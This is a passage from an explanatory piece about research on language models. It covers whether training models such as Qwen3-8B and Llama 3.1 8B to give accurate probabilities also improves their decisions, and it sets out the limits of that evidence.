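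Sun and colleagues also tested whether training a model to predict better makes it choose better. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-8B on the tables, on weather reports that might precede hail, and on clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's beliefs, but its decisions in separate conversations improved much less. The decisions improved more when the model could see the probability it had just reported. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions and hardly changed the reported beliefs. Beliefs and decisions both improved only when training rewarded accurate probabilities and good decisions together. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, and the improvements carried over to thresholds left out of training.

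In these small models, better forecasts did not necessarily lead to correspondingly better choices, and a model could learn to choose well without reporting better forecasts. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would be true of much larger models.

Nearly all this evidence comes from models already trained as assistants, and from single decisions with two or three options. None of the studies covers the leading models of December 2026 or decisions spread over a long task. Sobotka and colleagues found similar patterns in the pretrained versions of their models, but a pretrained model may make a bad move because it is correctly predicting a player who would make one.
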